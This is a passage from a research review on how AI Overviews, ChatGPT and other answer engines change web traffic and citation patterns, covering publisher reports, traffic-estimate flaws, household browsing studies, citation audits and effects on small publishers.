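Some French publishers reported little harm from AI Overviews at first, even though they had an interest in reporting it. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde's parent company, said the newspaper's audience hadn't dropped suddenly after the French launch, according to Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far*. The press association APIG, which had filed a complaint in August, also reported no massive effect at first. Yet Fernandez reports that visits to French general-news sites were about 22 percent lower in September 2026 than a year earlier, and that Le Monde's digital audience was down 19.6 percent. Both accounts can be true because ten of those twelve months came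 before the launch, so much of the fall may have happened before French readers saw any overviews.

### Estimated traffic and its flaws

Few outsiders can see a publisher's traffic records, so many studies use estimates from companies such as Similarweb and Semrush. *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (Smyrnaios, 2026) used Similarweb's figures to compare seven French news sites with six British ones. It found a steep general decline in traffic but no extra drop in France when AI Overviews arrived.

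Companies such as Similarweb estimate website visits by combining browsing data from panels of users with other sources and using statistical models to fill the gaps. In *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) examined Similarweb's estimates for two days when search engines broke down. Google had a worldwide disruption on May 1, 2024, and Bing was down for several hours on May 23. Visits from the affected search engine should have dipped each day, but the estimates for 7,791 busy websites showed no clear dip on either.

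An outage that lasts part of a day is a hard test for the estimates, which could still record a lasting change. But the researchers describe two ways modelling could distort even a lasting effect. The first is smoothing. If a company's estimate gives 60 percent weight to a site's current traffic and 40 percent to its past traffic, a sudden loss of 100 visits first appears as a loss of 60. The second is leakage between sources. If Google fails and people switch to Bing, visits from Bing rise, but a model that has learned that the two usually move together may report a fall.

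To see how much this could matter, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan simulated 120 days of traffic to two websites, one of which lost about 116 visits a day from day 60. They then applied three invented sets of processing rules to the same traffic. A difference-in-differences analysis of the processed data gave a loss of 68 visits a day, a loss of 170 and a gain of 34. The simulation shows that a well-designed comparison can't correct distorted data. It doesn't show that any company's estimates are this wrong, since the companies keep their methods secret. The researchers advise against using such estimates to measure cause and effect unless somebody has checked them against real counts.

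Smoothing could have hidden a sudden drop, so Smyrnaios's result is weak evidence that the French launch did no harm. His finding of a general decline is more reliable, especially as the French press's own audience figures also fell. The Wikipedia study doesn't have the smoothing problem because it uses counts from Wikimedia.

### Other reasons for falling traffic

Websites can lose visitors for many reasons that have nothing to do with generated answers:

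- Social networks may send fewer readers to outside sites.
- Google regularly changes its rankings, and it also chooses which articles to promote in Discover, its feed of recommended reading.
- An election or an international crisis can lift news traffic one year and leave the next year looking poor by comparison.
- Readers may move from a newspaper's website to its app, which reduces web visits without reducing the audience.

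Counting only visits from search removes the effect of social media, and comparing the same month in different years removes ordinary seasonal changes. Neither method accounts for a ranking change or an unusual year for news. A comparison group can account for these if they affect both groups equally. A Google ranking change that favours forums over newspapers would still distort a comparison of the two.

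### Testing Google's claim about total clicks

Google says that total clicks are stable and that reports of large losses rely on flawed methods, isolated examples or declines that began before its AI features arrived. Those criticisms are fair for several of the figures above, including DMG Media's 89 percent and any comparison that attributes a whole year's fall in France to a launch in July. They don't apply to the randomized experiments.

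Even a stable total wouldn't show that overviews do no harm, because without overviews, the growth in searching might have brought websites more visits. The effects also seem to differ between sites. Research by Zhang, Cui and Zhang, cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found that Reddit had more comments and commenters after overviews appeared, while Wikipedia lost visits.

Google could settle much of this with data only it has. For France, it could publish daily clicks to outside websites before and after July 22, and the same figures for countries that already had overviews. It would need to break the figures down by type of site and leave out YouTube, which it owns and which SE Ranking found to be the most-cited source in French overviews. A better test would withhold overviews from a random group of users for a year and report how many clicks they and other users made.

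Website owners can now supply some of the evidence. Search Console has begun to report on Google's generated answers, and Position Zéro's *Google IA* (2026) covers the first data on which kinds of content still get clicks from them. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out of the AI features to see how much traffic they had been sending. The site's ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out, which would make the net loss smaller than 21 percent. One site can't represent the web, but several hundred sites, chosen at random to opt out on different dates, could show what publishers gain or lose by taking part.

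## Browsing records of households

Wikimedia's counts show how many visits an article loses, but not what the missing readers did instead. Members of browsing panels install software that records the pages they open, so researchers can follow a household from a search engine or chatbot to a website, or see it stop before reaching one. Much of this evidence comes from the measurement company Comscore. At least four teams have used its American panel, so a flaw in it could affect all of their studies. Their main results also come from desktop computers, so they miss searches on phones.

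### Clicks with and without a summary

In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults, who opened Google's results pages about 91,000 times. About 18 percent of their searches produced an AI Overview. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* reports what people did next:

| Next step | Pages with an overview | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
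| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | about 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These figures are correlations and may not show the effect of overviews themselves, because Google shows overviews most often on questions, which might attract few clicks anyway. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for the length and wording of each search and for each person's usual tendency to click. On short searches, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high with an overview, and the gap narrowed on longer searches. But the model can't adjust for what people wanted, because the records don't contain that information.

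The researchers also didn't see the original results pages. They repeated the searches on April 10 and 11, when Google may have shown overviews for a slightly different set of searches. Such errors put some searches in the wrong group and probably make the gap look smaller than it was.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that overviews cause most of the gap in clicks. When they hid the overviews, people clicked almost as often on searches that would have shown one as on searches that never had one. So the kinds of search that trigger overviews don't seem to attract far fewer clicks by themselves, at least among the people in that experiment.

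### Sessions and queries

ChatGPT sends people to websites much less often than Google does. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a website visit, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. A session covers one conversation and ends when the household leaves it for more than an hour. It may contain a dozen questions, any of which could lead to a visit, so it has more chances to produce a referral than a query, which is a single search.

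The study's appendix allows fairer comparisons:

| Share followed by a referral | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT session against Google query | 5.4% | 31.1% |
| One message against one query | 1.3% | 31.1% |
| Session against session, amid visits to reference sites | 5.5% | 67.9% |
| Session against session, with no classifiable browsing nearby | 3.9% | 55.3% |

The gap is wider when both figures use the same units. The message figure covers only logged-in users in July 2025, the one month with good message records.

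Comscore doesn't record what people type, so the researchers couldn't exclude the many ChatGPT conversations that involve no web search. When they compared the two services within the same household, and among sessions surrounded by similar browsing, a gap of about 30 percentage points remained. The 5.4 percent figure is best read as a measure of the traffic websites receive from ChatGPT use as a whole, not of how often people follow a link when ChatGPT offers one.

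Over the ten months, 74.4 percent of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referral from it, compared with 9.6 percent for Google. Google sent about 187 times as many visits, close to the ratio of 190 that Ahrefs estimates. The share of ChatGPT sessions with a referral rose from 2.6 percent in October 2024 to a peak near 6.7 percent. The data end in July 2025, so the rate in late 2026 could be different.

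### The sites that ChatGPT sends people to

Shi and colleagues used a language model to sort websites by content and by source of income. One of the researchers labelled 100 sites independently and agreed with the model on 79 percent of the content labels and 87 percent of the income labels. The main differences in the two services' referrals were:

| Kind of site | ChatGPT's share minus Google's, in percentage points |
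|---|---|
| Reference and how-to | +13.1 |
| Online tools | +8.8 |
| Academic research | +5.4 |
| Software development | +4.7 |
| Social media and video | −15.7 |
| Funded by advertising, whatever the content | −27.5 |

Households used ChatGPT relatively often while browsing reference sites, but those sessions were among the least likely to produce a visit, so a larger share of ChatGPT's referrals doesn't mean more visitors. Advertising-funded sites, which earn money from page views, are in the worst position because ChatGPT refers few people to other sites and an unusually small share of them go to sites funded this way.

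ChatGPT's referrals were also less concentrated than Google's. With all households pooled, the HHI was 0.0055 for ChatGPT and 0.0191 for Google, equivalent to an even split among about 180 sites and 52 sites. Google's referrals were more concentrated in every subset of sites tested, and ChatGPT sent a larger share of its referrals to less prominent sites than Google did.

This may reflect what people use each service for more than how ChatGPT chooses links. Reddit, Amazon and TikTok all received a larger share of Google's referrals than of ChatGPT's. People often use Google to reach a site they already have in mind, such as Amazon, and have less reason to use ChatGPT for that. Referrals also cover only the links people opened, so they can't show whether the citations in ChatGPT's answers are concentrated.

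### Searching after people adopt a chatbot

Chatbots can also reduce visits to websites by replacing searches. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) studied this with Comscore records from 2022 and 2023. At that time, almost all chatbots answered from their training alone, without links, and Google had not yet launched AI Overviews. The study therefore shows what happens when people get answers from a chatbot, but it doesn't directly test today's answer engines.

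The researchers identified 2,041 people who used a chatbot in at least three consecutive weeks, and dated adoption to the first of those weeks. They compared people who had adopted chatbots with people who would do so later. Both groups eventually chose to use chatbots, so they are more alike than users and people who never start. The researchers also adjusted for how much each person was online, measured by visits to email, shopping and news sites.

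Before adoption, people made an average of 32.7 searches a week. In the first three weeks they made about 18 more than expected, and from week 3 to week 19 there was no clear difference. From week 20 onwards they made 7.1 fewer, a fall of 21.7 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from a fall of about 1 percent to a fall of 43 percent.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* says people spent the 20-week delay learning which questions a chatbot could handle. That is plausible, but the article also says nothing happened for five months, which leaves out the initial jump. Padilla and colleagues think the jump comes partly from their definition of adoption, which requires using a chatbot three weeks in a row and so picks out weeks when people are at their computers. Starting a course or looking for a job may also lead someone to begin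 using a chatbot and search more at the same time.

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied a similar method to newer data on 1,008 households that adopted ChatGPT in 2024 and 2025. Weekly searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose by about nine in the first four weeks. By weeks 20 to 30 they were 13.8 lower, a decrease equal to 39 percent of the earlier average. Households that adopted after ChatGPT's web search became available to everyone reduced their searching sooner, but this difference shrank by about two-fifths when the researchers followed a fixed set of only 54 later adopters.

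In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied 4,394 people who adopted chatbots between August 2023 and January 2024. They found a brief rise in searching but no clear lasting fall. This is compatible with Padilla and colleagues' results, because the analysis in *Beyond Search* stops 12 weeks after adoption and Padilla and colleagues found a fall only from about week 20.

### The February 2025 expansion

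Households choose when to adopt ChatGPT, and whatever prompts them to start could also change how much they search. Shi and colleagues therefore looked for a change whose timing households didn't choose. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared two groups of households, 945 that had used ChatGPT only without an account and 429 that had used Google's chatbot, Gemini, but not ChatGPT.

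The first group used ChatGPT more after the expansion, but its conventional searching showed no overall change relative to the Gemini group, with a margin of error of nearly four searches a week in either direction. Households that had previously made no more than about 18 searches a week made 3.7 fewer, a drop of 36 percent. For households that had searched more, the estimate was a rise of 2.9 a week, too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

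Over nine weeks, the households that searched less made about 33 fewer searches but gained only about one recorded ChatGPT session. A single conversation is unlikely to replace that many searches. The session count probably misses much of the increase in ChatGPT use, because Comscore records very few conversations by people without an account. But the decline in searches could also have another cause that affected ChatGPT households more than Gemini households.

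The researchers chose their method, and the division by earlier searching, after comparing alternatives, which makes a chance finding more likely. They call the result exploratory. They also estimated that visits from search engines fell by 46 percent for online tools and 27 percent for brands' own websites, but neither fall was clear when they used a second estimation method. The expansion is therefore only weak evidence that ChatGPT's search feature, rather than chatbots in general, replaces conventional searches.

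### Large and small sites

Padilla and colleagues also measured what happened to people's visits after they adopted a chatbot. They counted "URL calls", the requests that a browser makes as it loads pages, and one page can produce many of them. They ranked websites by traffic and divided them into four groups, each with about a quarter of all calls:

| Group of sites | Number of sites | Change in calls from week 20 |
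|---|---|---|
| Most visited | 7 | No significant change |
| Next quarter | 39 | No significant change |
| Next quarter | 821 | No significant change |
| All other sites | 4,532,215 | −41.8% |

The claim that chatbots reduced traffic to the smallest sites by 42 percent comes from the last row. That row covers every site outside the largest 867, including some substantial publishers as well as personal blogs. The study gives one average for the whole group, so it can't show whether the smallest sites lost the largest share of their traffic. The 95 percent confidence interval for that average runs from a fall of about 6 percent to a fall of 78 percent.

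The contrast with large sites is also less certain than it looks. For the 500 largest, the estimate was a rise of 12 percent, but the interval ran from a 20 percent fall to a 44 percent rise, so the finding of "no significant loss" doesn't rule out a considerable loss.

The 41.8 percent figure needs caution because the study's percentages don't simply measure the share of its old audience that a site lost. For online learning platforms, the estimated loss was 124 calls a week, more than twice the 56 that people made before adoption. The estimate can exceed the earlier average because it compares adopters with people who hadn't yet adopted, whose use of these sites may have grown in the meantime.

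Lost searches may explain only part of the fall in calls. Visits from search engines to the sites that received the fewest such visits dropped by 20.6 percent, half as much as calls did, and that estimate was only marginally significant. Total visits from search engines showed no clear change. People may also have stopped going directly to some sites, such as those they used for homework.

### More sites per person

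Gholami and colleagues found that people visited more distinct websites after adopting a chatbot. The number rose immediately and stayed higher for several weeks, though the increase shrank. Small sites could still lose traffic, because a person who opens one page on each of ten sites visits more sites but fewer pages than a person who reads 20 pages across five.

One possible explanation is that people save time by using a chatbot and spend it elsewhere online. *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, an article by a researcher from another study of household browsing, reports that people who adopted ChatGPT spent more time browsing for leisure. Extra visits to entertainment sites would do little to help a site that explains tax law. People may also adopt a chatbot when they face a complicated task, such as planning a move, that would have led them to visit more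 sites anyway.

In a separate part of the study, Gholami and colleagues used a browser extension to follow 308 people, most of them recruited through Facebook advertisements. People visited more sites in browsing sessions with at least one AI Overview than in sessions without any, even after the researchers adjusted for session length. This is consistent with Pew's finding of fewer clicks per results page, because the more searches somebody makes in a session, the more likely they are both to see an overview and to visit many sites.

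Among the same 308 people, traffic was no more concentrated after chatbot use than after a search. The researchers looked at the outside websites that people visited within five minutes of each question. Among people who used both tools, the average HHI was 0.639 after chatbot questions and 0.644 after searches.

But these visits aren't necessarily referrals, since people could have typed an address or made a Google search during those five minutes. By this measure, about 70 percent of chatbot questions were followed by an outside visit, far above the 5.4 percent of sessions in which Shi and colleagues recorded a referral. Shi and colleagues also found that people had used a search engine within half an hour of 79 percent of ChatGPT sessions. The referral figures from Shi and colleagues are therefore better evidence about the links people follow from a chatbot.

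### Few referrals and many lost searches

ChatGPT's referrals can favour small sites while its use reduces the number of visitors those sites get, if it sends few referrals and replaces many searches. The following numbers are invented to show how.

Suppose some households make 1,000 searches a week. In 400 of them, people are looking for a particular website, and those searches lead to 200 visits, all to large sites. The other 600 are questions, which lead to 100 visits to large sites and 100 to small ones. Now suppose the households take 240 of those questions to a chatbot instead. Five percent of the questions they ask the chatbot lead to a visit, and three in four of those visits are to small sites.

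| Weekly visits (invented) | Before | After, from search | After, from the chatbot | After, total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sites | 300 | 260 | 3 | 263 | −12% |
| Small sites | 100 | 60 | 9 | 69 | −31% |
| Small sites' share | 25% | 19% | 75% | 21% | |

Nine of the 12 visits the chatbot sends go to small sites, but those sites have lost 40 visits from search. To make up the loss, about 22 percent of the questions put to the chatbot would have to lead to a visit. A study of the chatbot's referrals alone would show that it spreads visits more widely than Google, even though reading overall has shifted towards large sites.

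The result depends on which searches disappear. If the households had instead moved the same proportion of each kind of search to the chatbot, 240 in total, and received the same number of referrals from it, small sites would still have lost 15 percent of their visits. But their share of visits would have risen from 25 to 27 percent, because large sites would have lost a larger percentage. A loss of visits to small sites therefore does not by itself show that visits have become more concentrated.

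There is little evidence about which kinds of searches disappear. Padilla and colleagues found that searches containing a question word fell by 33 percent. They estimated that searches consisting only of a website's name fell by 30 percent, but that estimate was less precise and not statistically significant. The difference in significance fits the first version of the example, but the two estimates are so close that the study doesn't establish that people kept using search engines to reach particular sites while taking their questions elsewhere.

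### Spread across households, concentrated within them

Shi and colleagues found no sign that individual households spread their ChatGPT referrals more widely than their Google referrals, even though ChatGPT referrals were less concentrated when pooled across households. In weeks when a household had at least ten referrals from each service, its ChatGPT referrals were more concentrated on average, with an HHI of 0.130 against 0.077 for Google, adjusted for the number of sites visited. The adjusted index is undefined when a household visited only one site through a service that week, so the comparison leaves out these cases, which are the most concentrated.

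Another invented example shows how both findings can hold. Twenty households each follow ten links from ChatGPT and ten from Google in a week. From ChatGPT, each household makes eight visits to a specialist site that no other household uses and two to Wikipedia. From Google, each household makes five visits to YouTube and one visit to each of five sites that no other household uses.

| Ordinary HHI (invented) | ChatGPT | Google |
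|---|---|---|
| Within each household | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| All households pooled | 0.07 | 0.25 |

Within each household, ChatGPT's referrals are more concentrated than Google's because one site dominates. Across all households they are less concentrated, because ChatGPT's dominant site varies by household, while every household goes to YouTube from Google.

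## Audits of the sources that answers cite

Researchers use audits to find out which links answer engines offer people, because browsing records show only which links people opened. In an audit, researchers submit a set of queries to one or more engines and record the pages each answer cites. The most informative audits also save the ordinary search results for the same queries, which show what readers would have seen without a generated answer.

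### How collection methods change the count

Audits disagree even about how many sources an answer cites. Three of them report differing averages for ChatGPT and Perplexity. One of the three, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) by Allaham and Diakopoulos, mainly looks for AI-written pages among the citations.

| Sources per answer | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| *What Drives AI Citations?* | 2.0 | 0.3 |
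| *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, by type of question | 3.4 to 9.2 | 13.1 to 17.7 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 14.7 | 7.9 |

Audits differ in the questions they ask, the model versions they test, and how researchers reach the engines. *Sources of Truth* (2026) uses questions about mental health to compare the public products with models that developers reach through programming interfaces. In English, ChatGPT cited 641 websites, while OpenAI's smaller interface model, gpt-5.4-mini, cited only 21, partly because it searched the web for half of all requests. Its ten most-cited websites received 97.4 percent of its English citations, compared with 52.0 percent for ChatGPT. An audit that relies on an interface can therefore greatly overstate how concentrated a product's citations are, although Google's and Perplexity's models gave results much closer to those of their products.

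### Overlap with ordinary results

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google's ordinary results with the output of five AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. The 4,706 English queries included old Bing searches, questions to chatbots, political topics and product reviews. Fewer than half of the pages linked in Google's AI Overviews were among the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and less than 60 percent were in the top 100.

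The overlap is greater for websites than for pages, because an overview may cite a different page on a website that ranks well. On average, 47 percent of the websites in an overview also appeared in the top ten. Xu and colleagues found almost the same figure, 48 percent, for trending queries in spring 2026.

Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, compared Google's own services with one another. In December 2025 they submitted 11,500 queries to Google Search and to its chatbot, Gemini, and then analysed the 7,439 queries for which the ordinary results, the AI Overview and Gemini all supplied sources. They measured overlap as the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either list:

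| Pair of lists | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary results | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary results | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |

Two lists of nine pages with three in common contain 15 distinct pages, so their overlap is 3/15, or 0.20. A typical overview therefore shares just under three of its nine or so sources with the ordinary results. The lists were similar in length, so the low overlap doesn't come from one service supplying many more links than another.

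Ordinary search engines also disagree with one another. On a related measure that gives more weight to the top of each list, Google's ordinary results scored 0.23 for similarity to AI Overviews and 0.14 for similarity to Bing's results, although the Bing comparison used only 100 queries. Switching from Google to Bing would have changed the list of sources at least as much as the arrival of overviews did. But few people use Bing, while Google shows overviews to most people who search the web.

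Low overlap means that overviews display some websites that readers wouldn't otherwise have seen near the top of the page, and leave out others. It doesn't show whether the websites that gain are large or small.

### The popularity of cited websites

To measure size, both teams looked up the cited websites in Tranco, a public ranking of the million most popular sites. These are the shares of sources that belonged to the top 1,000:

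| | Ordinary Google results | AI Overviews | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsten and colleagues, all sources | 38% | 34% | – |
| Grossman and colleagues, all sources | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| Grossman and colleagues, first source only | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

Across all the sources they list, AI Overviews include only slightly fewer of the biggest websites than ordinary search results do. The gap is much wider for the first source listed, which matters because Google displays three sources and hides the rest until the reader asks for them. Gemini's citations skew toward smaller sites partly because some large publishers have used robots.txt to keep their pages out of it. It never cited 21 popular publishers that had done so, including The New York Times and the BBC.

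In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, covering 243 countries, and collected 2.8 million results. AI search linked to the top 1,000 websites significantly more often than ordinary search did, and to less popular ones significantly less often. With so many results, however, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Kirsten and colleagues used only English queries from two countries, so geography may explain some of the disagreement. The differences in the table are also small enough that another mix of queries could reverse them.

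Whether AI engines cite more popular websites than ordinary search engines can also depend on which search engine they are compared with. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, compared six AI engines with Google and Bing. Their 55,936 queries included trending keywords, related questions suggested by Google, and controversial questions from Quora. The median cited website had a Tranco rank of 746 for Google and 2,412 for Bing, where a lower number means a more popular site. ChatGPT's median was 713, Perplexity's 1,362 and AI Mode's 1,809. All three typically cited more popular websites than Bing, but only ChatGPT cited more popular ones than Google.

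### Fewer sources in one answer or in all answers

Zhang and colleagues found that an AI answer had an average of 4.3 links to 3.4 different websites, while a page of ordinary results had 10.3 links to 7.3 websites. Somebody who asks one question therefore sees fewer sources, but the engine may still cite a wide range of websites across all its answers.

Suppose people ask 100 questions, and ordinary search returns ten links for each. Five links go to the same large websites every time, and five go to specialist sites that appear for no other question. Engine A cites two of that question's specialist sites in each answer. Engine B cites the same ten websites in every answer.

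| Invented example | Ordinary search | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites per question | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Websites across all questions | 505 | 200 | 10 |
| HHI | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| Effective number of websites | 20 | 200 | 10 |

Engine A cites the fewest sources per answer but spreads its citations most evenly across the web, while Engine B cites many sources per answer and has the most concentrated citations overall. The number of links per answer therefore doesn't measure how widely an engine spreads its citations, which is what matters to publishers.

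Zhang and colleagues also measured concentration across all answers using the Gini coefficient, which was lower for every AI engine than for Google or Bing on the same queries. They resampled the queries 1,000 times to see which differences could be due to chance. Only Gemini and xAI's Grok were clearly less concentrated than both search engines. ChatGPT was less concentrated than Google but not clearly less than Bing, while AI Mode, Copilot and Perplexity showed no clear difference from either.

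The results for Gemini and Grok are weaker evidence than they seem, because 38 percent of Gemini's answers and 82 percent of Grok's cited no website. When an engine makes few citations, popular websites have fewer chances to accumulate more citations than other sites. This can lower the engine's Gini coefficient even if it is no more likely to cite smaller sites.

Xu and colleagues found a larger contrast on Google. The ten most-cited hosts (web addresses such as en.wikipedia.org) received 29.7 percent of the citations in AI Overviews, while the ten most frequent hosts among the other links on the same results pages received 54.5 percent of those links. But the researchers counted about 32 links per page, far more than the usual ten results. Of these, 49.9 percent led to social networks and other platforms for users' posts, such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14.2 percent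 of the citations.

The contrast disappears when those platforms are excluded. Hosts outside the top 100 received 42.9 percent of all citations and 27.7 percent of the other links. If the platforms are all in the top 100, excluding them raises these shares to about 50 percent of citations and about 55 percent of links. By this rough calculation, overviews send fewer links to the big platforms but don't spread their other citations any more widely than the results page spreads its links.

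Overall, comparisons on identical queries give little support to the claim that generated answers concentrate citations. The main evidence for that claim is the result from Aral and colleagues.

### Gini coefficients from separate audits

Several other audits report high Gini coefficients but don't include ordinary search results for comparison. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) put 32 German-language questions on commercial topics, chosen for the Swiss market, to four engines almost daily for about seven weeks. They found an average Gini coefficient of 0.715. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) submitted 500 queries in English and Chinese to Google and to Baidu, China's leading search engine. Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) covers only citations of news outlets.

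| Audit | What it counts | Lowest Gini | Highest Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schulte and colleagues | Websites, over many repeated runs | 0.67 (Perplexity) | 0.78 (AI Mode) |
| Li and colleagues | Hosts, at most once per overview | 0.46 (Google, English) | 0.90 (Baidu, Chinese) |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Websites | 0.49 (Copilot) | 0.65 (ChatGPT) |
| *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* | News outlets only | 0.69 (Google) | 0.83 (OpenAI) |

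These values cannot be ranked against one another, because the questions differed and because the number of runs alone can change the coefficient a great deal. Suppose an engine answers one question each day, citing the same five websites and five new ones each time. On the first day all ten sites have one citation each, so the Gini coefficient is 0. After 45 days of choosing sources in the same way, five sites have 45 citations each and 225 sites have one, so the coefficient is 0.48.

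The counting rules also affect the results. Li and colleagues count a host once per overview, however often the overview cites it. They also treat Baidu's encyclopedia and its question-and-answer site as separate hosts, which understates the share of citations that goes to Baidu.

Rarely cited websites can also raise the Gini coefficient. In Yang's audit, Perplexity has a higher coefficient than Google (0.77 against 0.69), even though its 20 most-cited outlets received a smaller share of its citations (28.5 percent against 31.9 percent). Perplexity cited 1,430 outlets and Google 881, and including many outlets with very few citations makes the distribution more unequal. A very unequal distribution can still include many sources. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) found that 80 percent of the citations went to 18 percent of the websites, which amounted to 3,863 websites.

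Comparisons within one audit are safer. Li and colleagues used the same questions and counting rules for both companies, so the gap between Baidu's 0.90 and Google's 0.50 in Chinese probably reflects a real difference in the sources displayed. The most-cited host received 27.1 percent of citations on Baidu and 6.6 percent on Google. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Baidu's chatbot, Wenxin, where 20 websites received 70.8 percent of citations. The equivalent figure for DeepSeek, another Chinese chatbot, was 20.5 percent. Wenxin's most-cited source was Baijiahao, Baidu's own publishing platform.

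Even this gap doesn't show that written answers concentrate attention more than ordinary search results do. Li and colleagues didn't compare Baidu's overviews with its ordinary results, which may favour Baidu's own services just as much.

### Different sources for the same question

Most auditors ask each question only once, although an engine may cite different pages a few minutes later. Grossman and colleagues submitted each of 100 queries twice at the same moment. The average overlap between the two lists was 0.78 for ordinary search results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Overviews were also more sensitive to trivial changes in wording, such as "what's" instead of "what is".

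Schulte and colleagues found less stability. The average overlap from one day to the next ranged from 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the type of product. When they repeated questions within 24 hours, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.43. Since waiting a day made almost no difference, most of the variation seems to come from chance in how the engines search and write, not from changes on the web. The researchers interpret an overlap of 0.35 as meaning that about 65 percent of sources change each day, which overstates the turnover. If both lists are the same length, about half of one day's sources return the next day at that level of overlap.

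Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, found similar daily turnover, but used only 15 questions and data from a company that monitors AI citations. The lists change more over longer periods. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the overlap was 45 percent for ordinary results and 18 percent for AI Overviews.

This instability can widen the range of websites that an engine cites. If an engine picks four sources at random from 20 suitable ones for each answer, it will cite all 20 over many answers. An audit that runs each question once would miss most of them. For a publisher, one appearance in an answer is also weak evidence of regular exposure.

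The answers vary as well. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) collected 60,000 responses to 200 prompts that asked for lists, such as recommended products. Two answers from the same engine to the same prompt had different first items 32 percent of the time. Answers that shared more sources were only slightly more alike, so citing the same sources each time wouldn't guarantee the same answer.

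### Pages read but not credited

Answer engines also read some pages that they don't cite. Strauss and colleagues define the "attribution gap" as the number of relevant websites that a model visits minus the number it cites. In their logs from spring 2025, 61 percent of answers had a gap.

The study compared the AI models using a two-part statistical model. The first part estimates how likely an answer is to leave any visited website uncited, and the second estimates how many it leaves out when it does. The study adjusted for the topic and length of the answer, among other things, and found that Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar each left about three relevant websites uncited on a typical query.

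Strauss and colleagues also compared models that had answered the same query. Each additional website visited came with 0.19 to 0.45 additional citations, depending on the model and its settings. They conclude that companies could design their systems to credit more of their sources.

The gap is an imperfect measure of uncredited use. The researchers assume that every website in the logs was relevant, but a model may open a page that doesn't help with the answer, which would make the gap too large. Incomplete logs make the gap too small, and 7 percent of the citations by OpenAI's GPT-4o models led to pages that didn't appear in the logs. A gap of zero can also mean that the model answered from its training without searching, as happened in 34 percent of Gemini's answers.

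Some cited pages contribute very little to the answer. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the summaries from three AI search systems with the sources they cited. Long pages and Wikipedia influenced the summaries more than their share of the citations would suggest, while short pages and government sources influenced them less. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* found that news pages had less influence on average than encyclopedia pages. A list of citations may therefore look more varied than the material the answer draws on.

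A longer list of sources doesn't guarantee broader content either. For each query, Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to identify the main ideas that came up across all the engines. On average, AI answers covered 71 to 78 percent of these ideas, and the text shown in ordinary results covered 78 percent. Aral and colleagues found that AI results varied less in content than ordinary results in every subject category.

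### From citations to readers

An audit counts citations, which rarely lead to visits. The Pew Research Center recorded clicks on cited sources in about 1 percent of overviews. At that rate, 1,000 overviews with eight sources each would contain 8,000 citations and produce about ten visits. Even if the citations were spread across thousands of small websites, all ten visits could go to large ones.

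Most audits also give every query the same weight, although people search for some things far more often than others. A website cited in the answer to one very common question may reach more people than one cited in the answers to a hundred obscure questions. Audits that use trending queries partly avoid this problem, but they over-represent subjects that are briefly popular. About half of the queries Xu and colleagues submitted were about sport.

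## Small, local and dissenting publishers

Overall measures of concentration can't show which kinds of publisher gain or lose. Debates about answer engines often treat publishers with little traffic, publishers that serve one place or language, and publishers that disagree with most other sources as a single group. But a publisher of one kind need not be either of the others. A recipe blog may have few readers but no particular region and no unusual opinions. The Journal de Montréal serves French speakers in Quebec, where it is one of the most widely read newspapers. A website that disputes official dietary advice may have a large international audience.

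### Search losses by publisher size

The best-known figures on small publishers come from Chartbeat, which sells traffic-measurement tools to thousands of websites around the world. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) published them in March 2026, and they cover roughly the two years before that:

| Publisher size | Average page views per day | Change in visits from search |
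|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000–10,000 | −60% |
| Medium | 10,000–100,000 | −47% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | −22% |

Small publishers kept 40 of every 100 search visits they used to get, while large ones kept 78, so small publishers' search traffic roughly halved relative to that of large ones. Consistent with this, Padilla and colleagues found that chatbot users made fewer calls to sites outside the largest 867.

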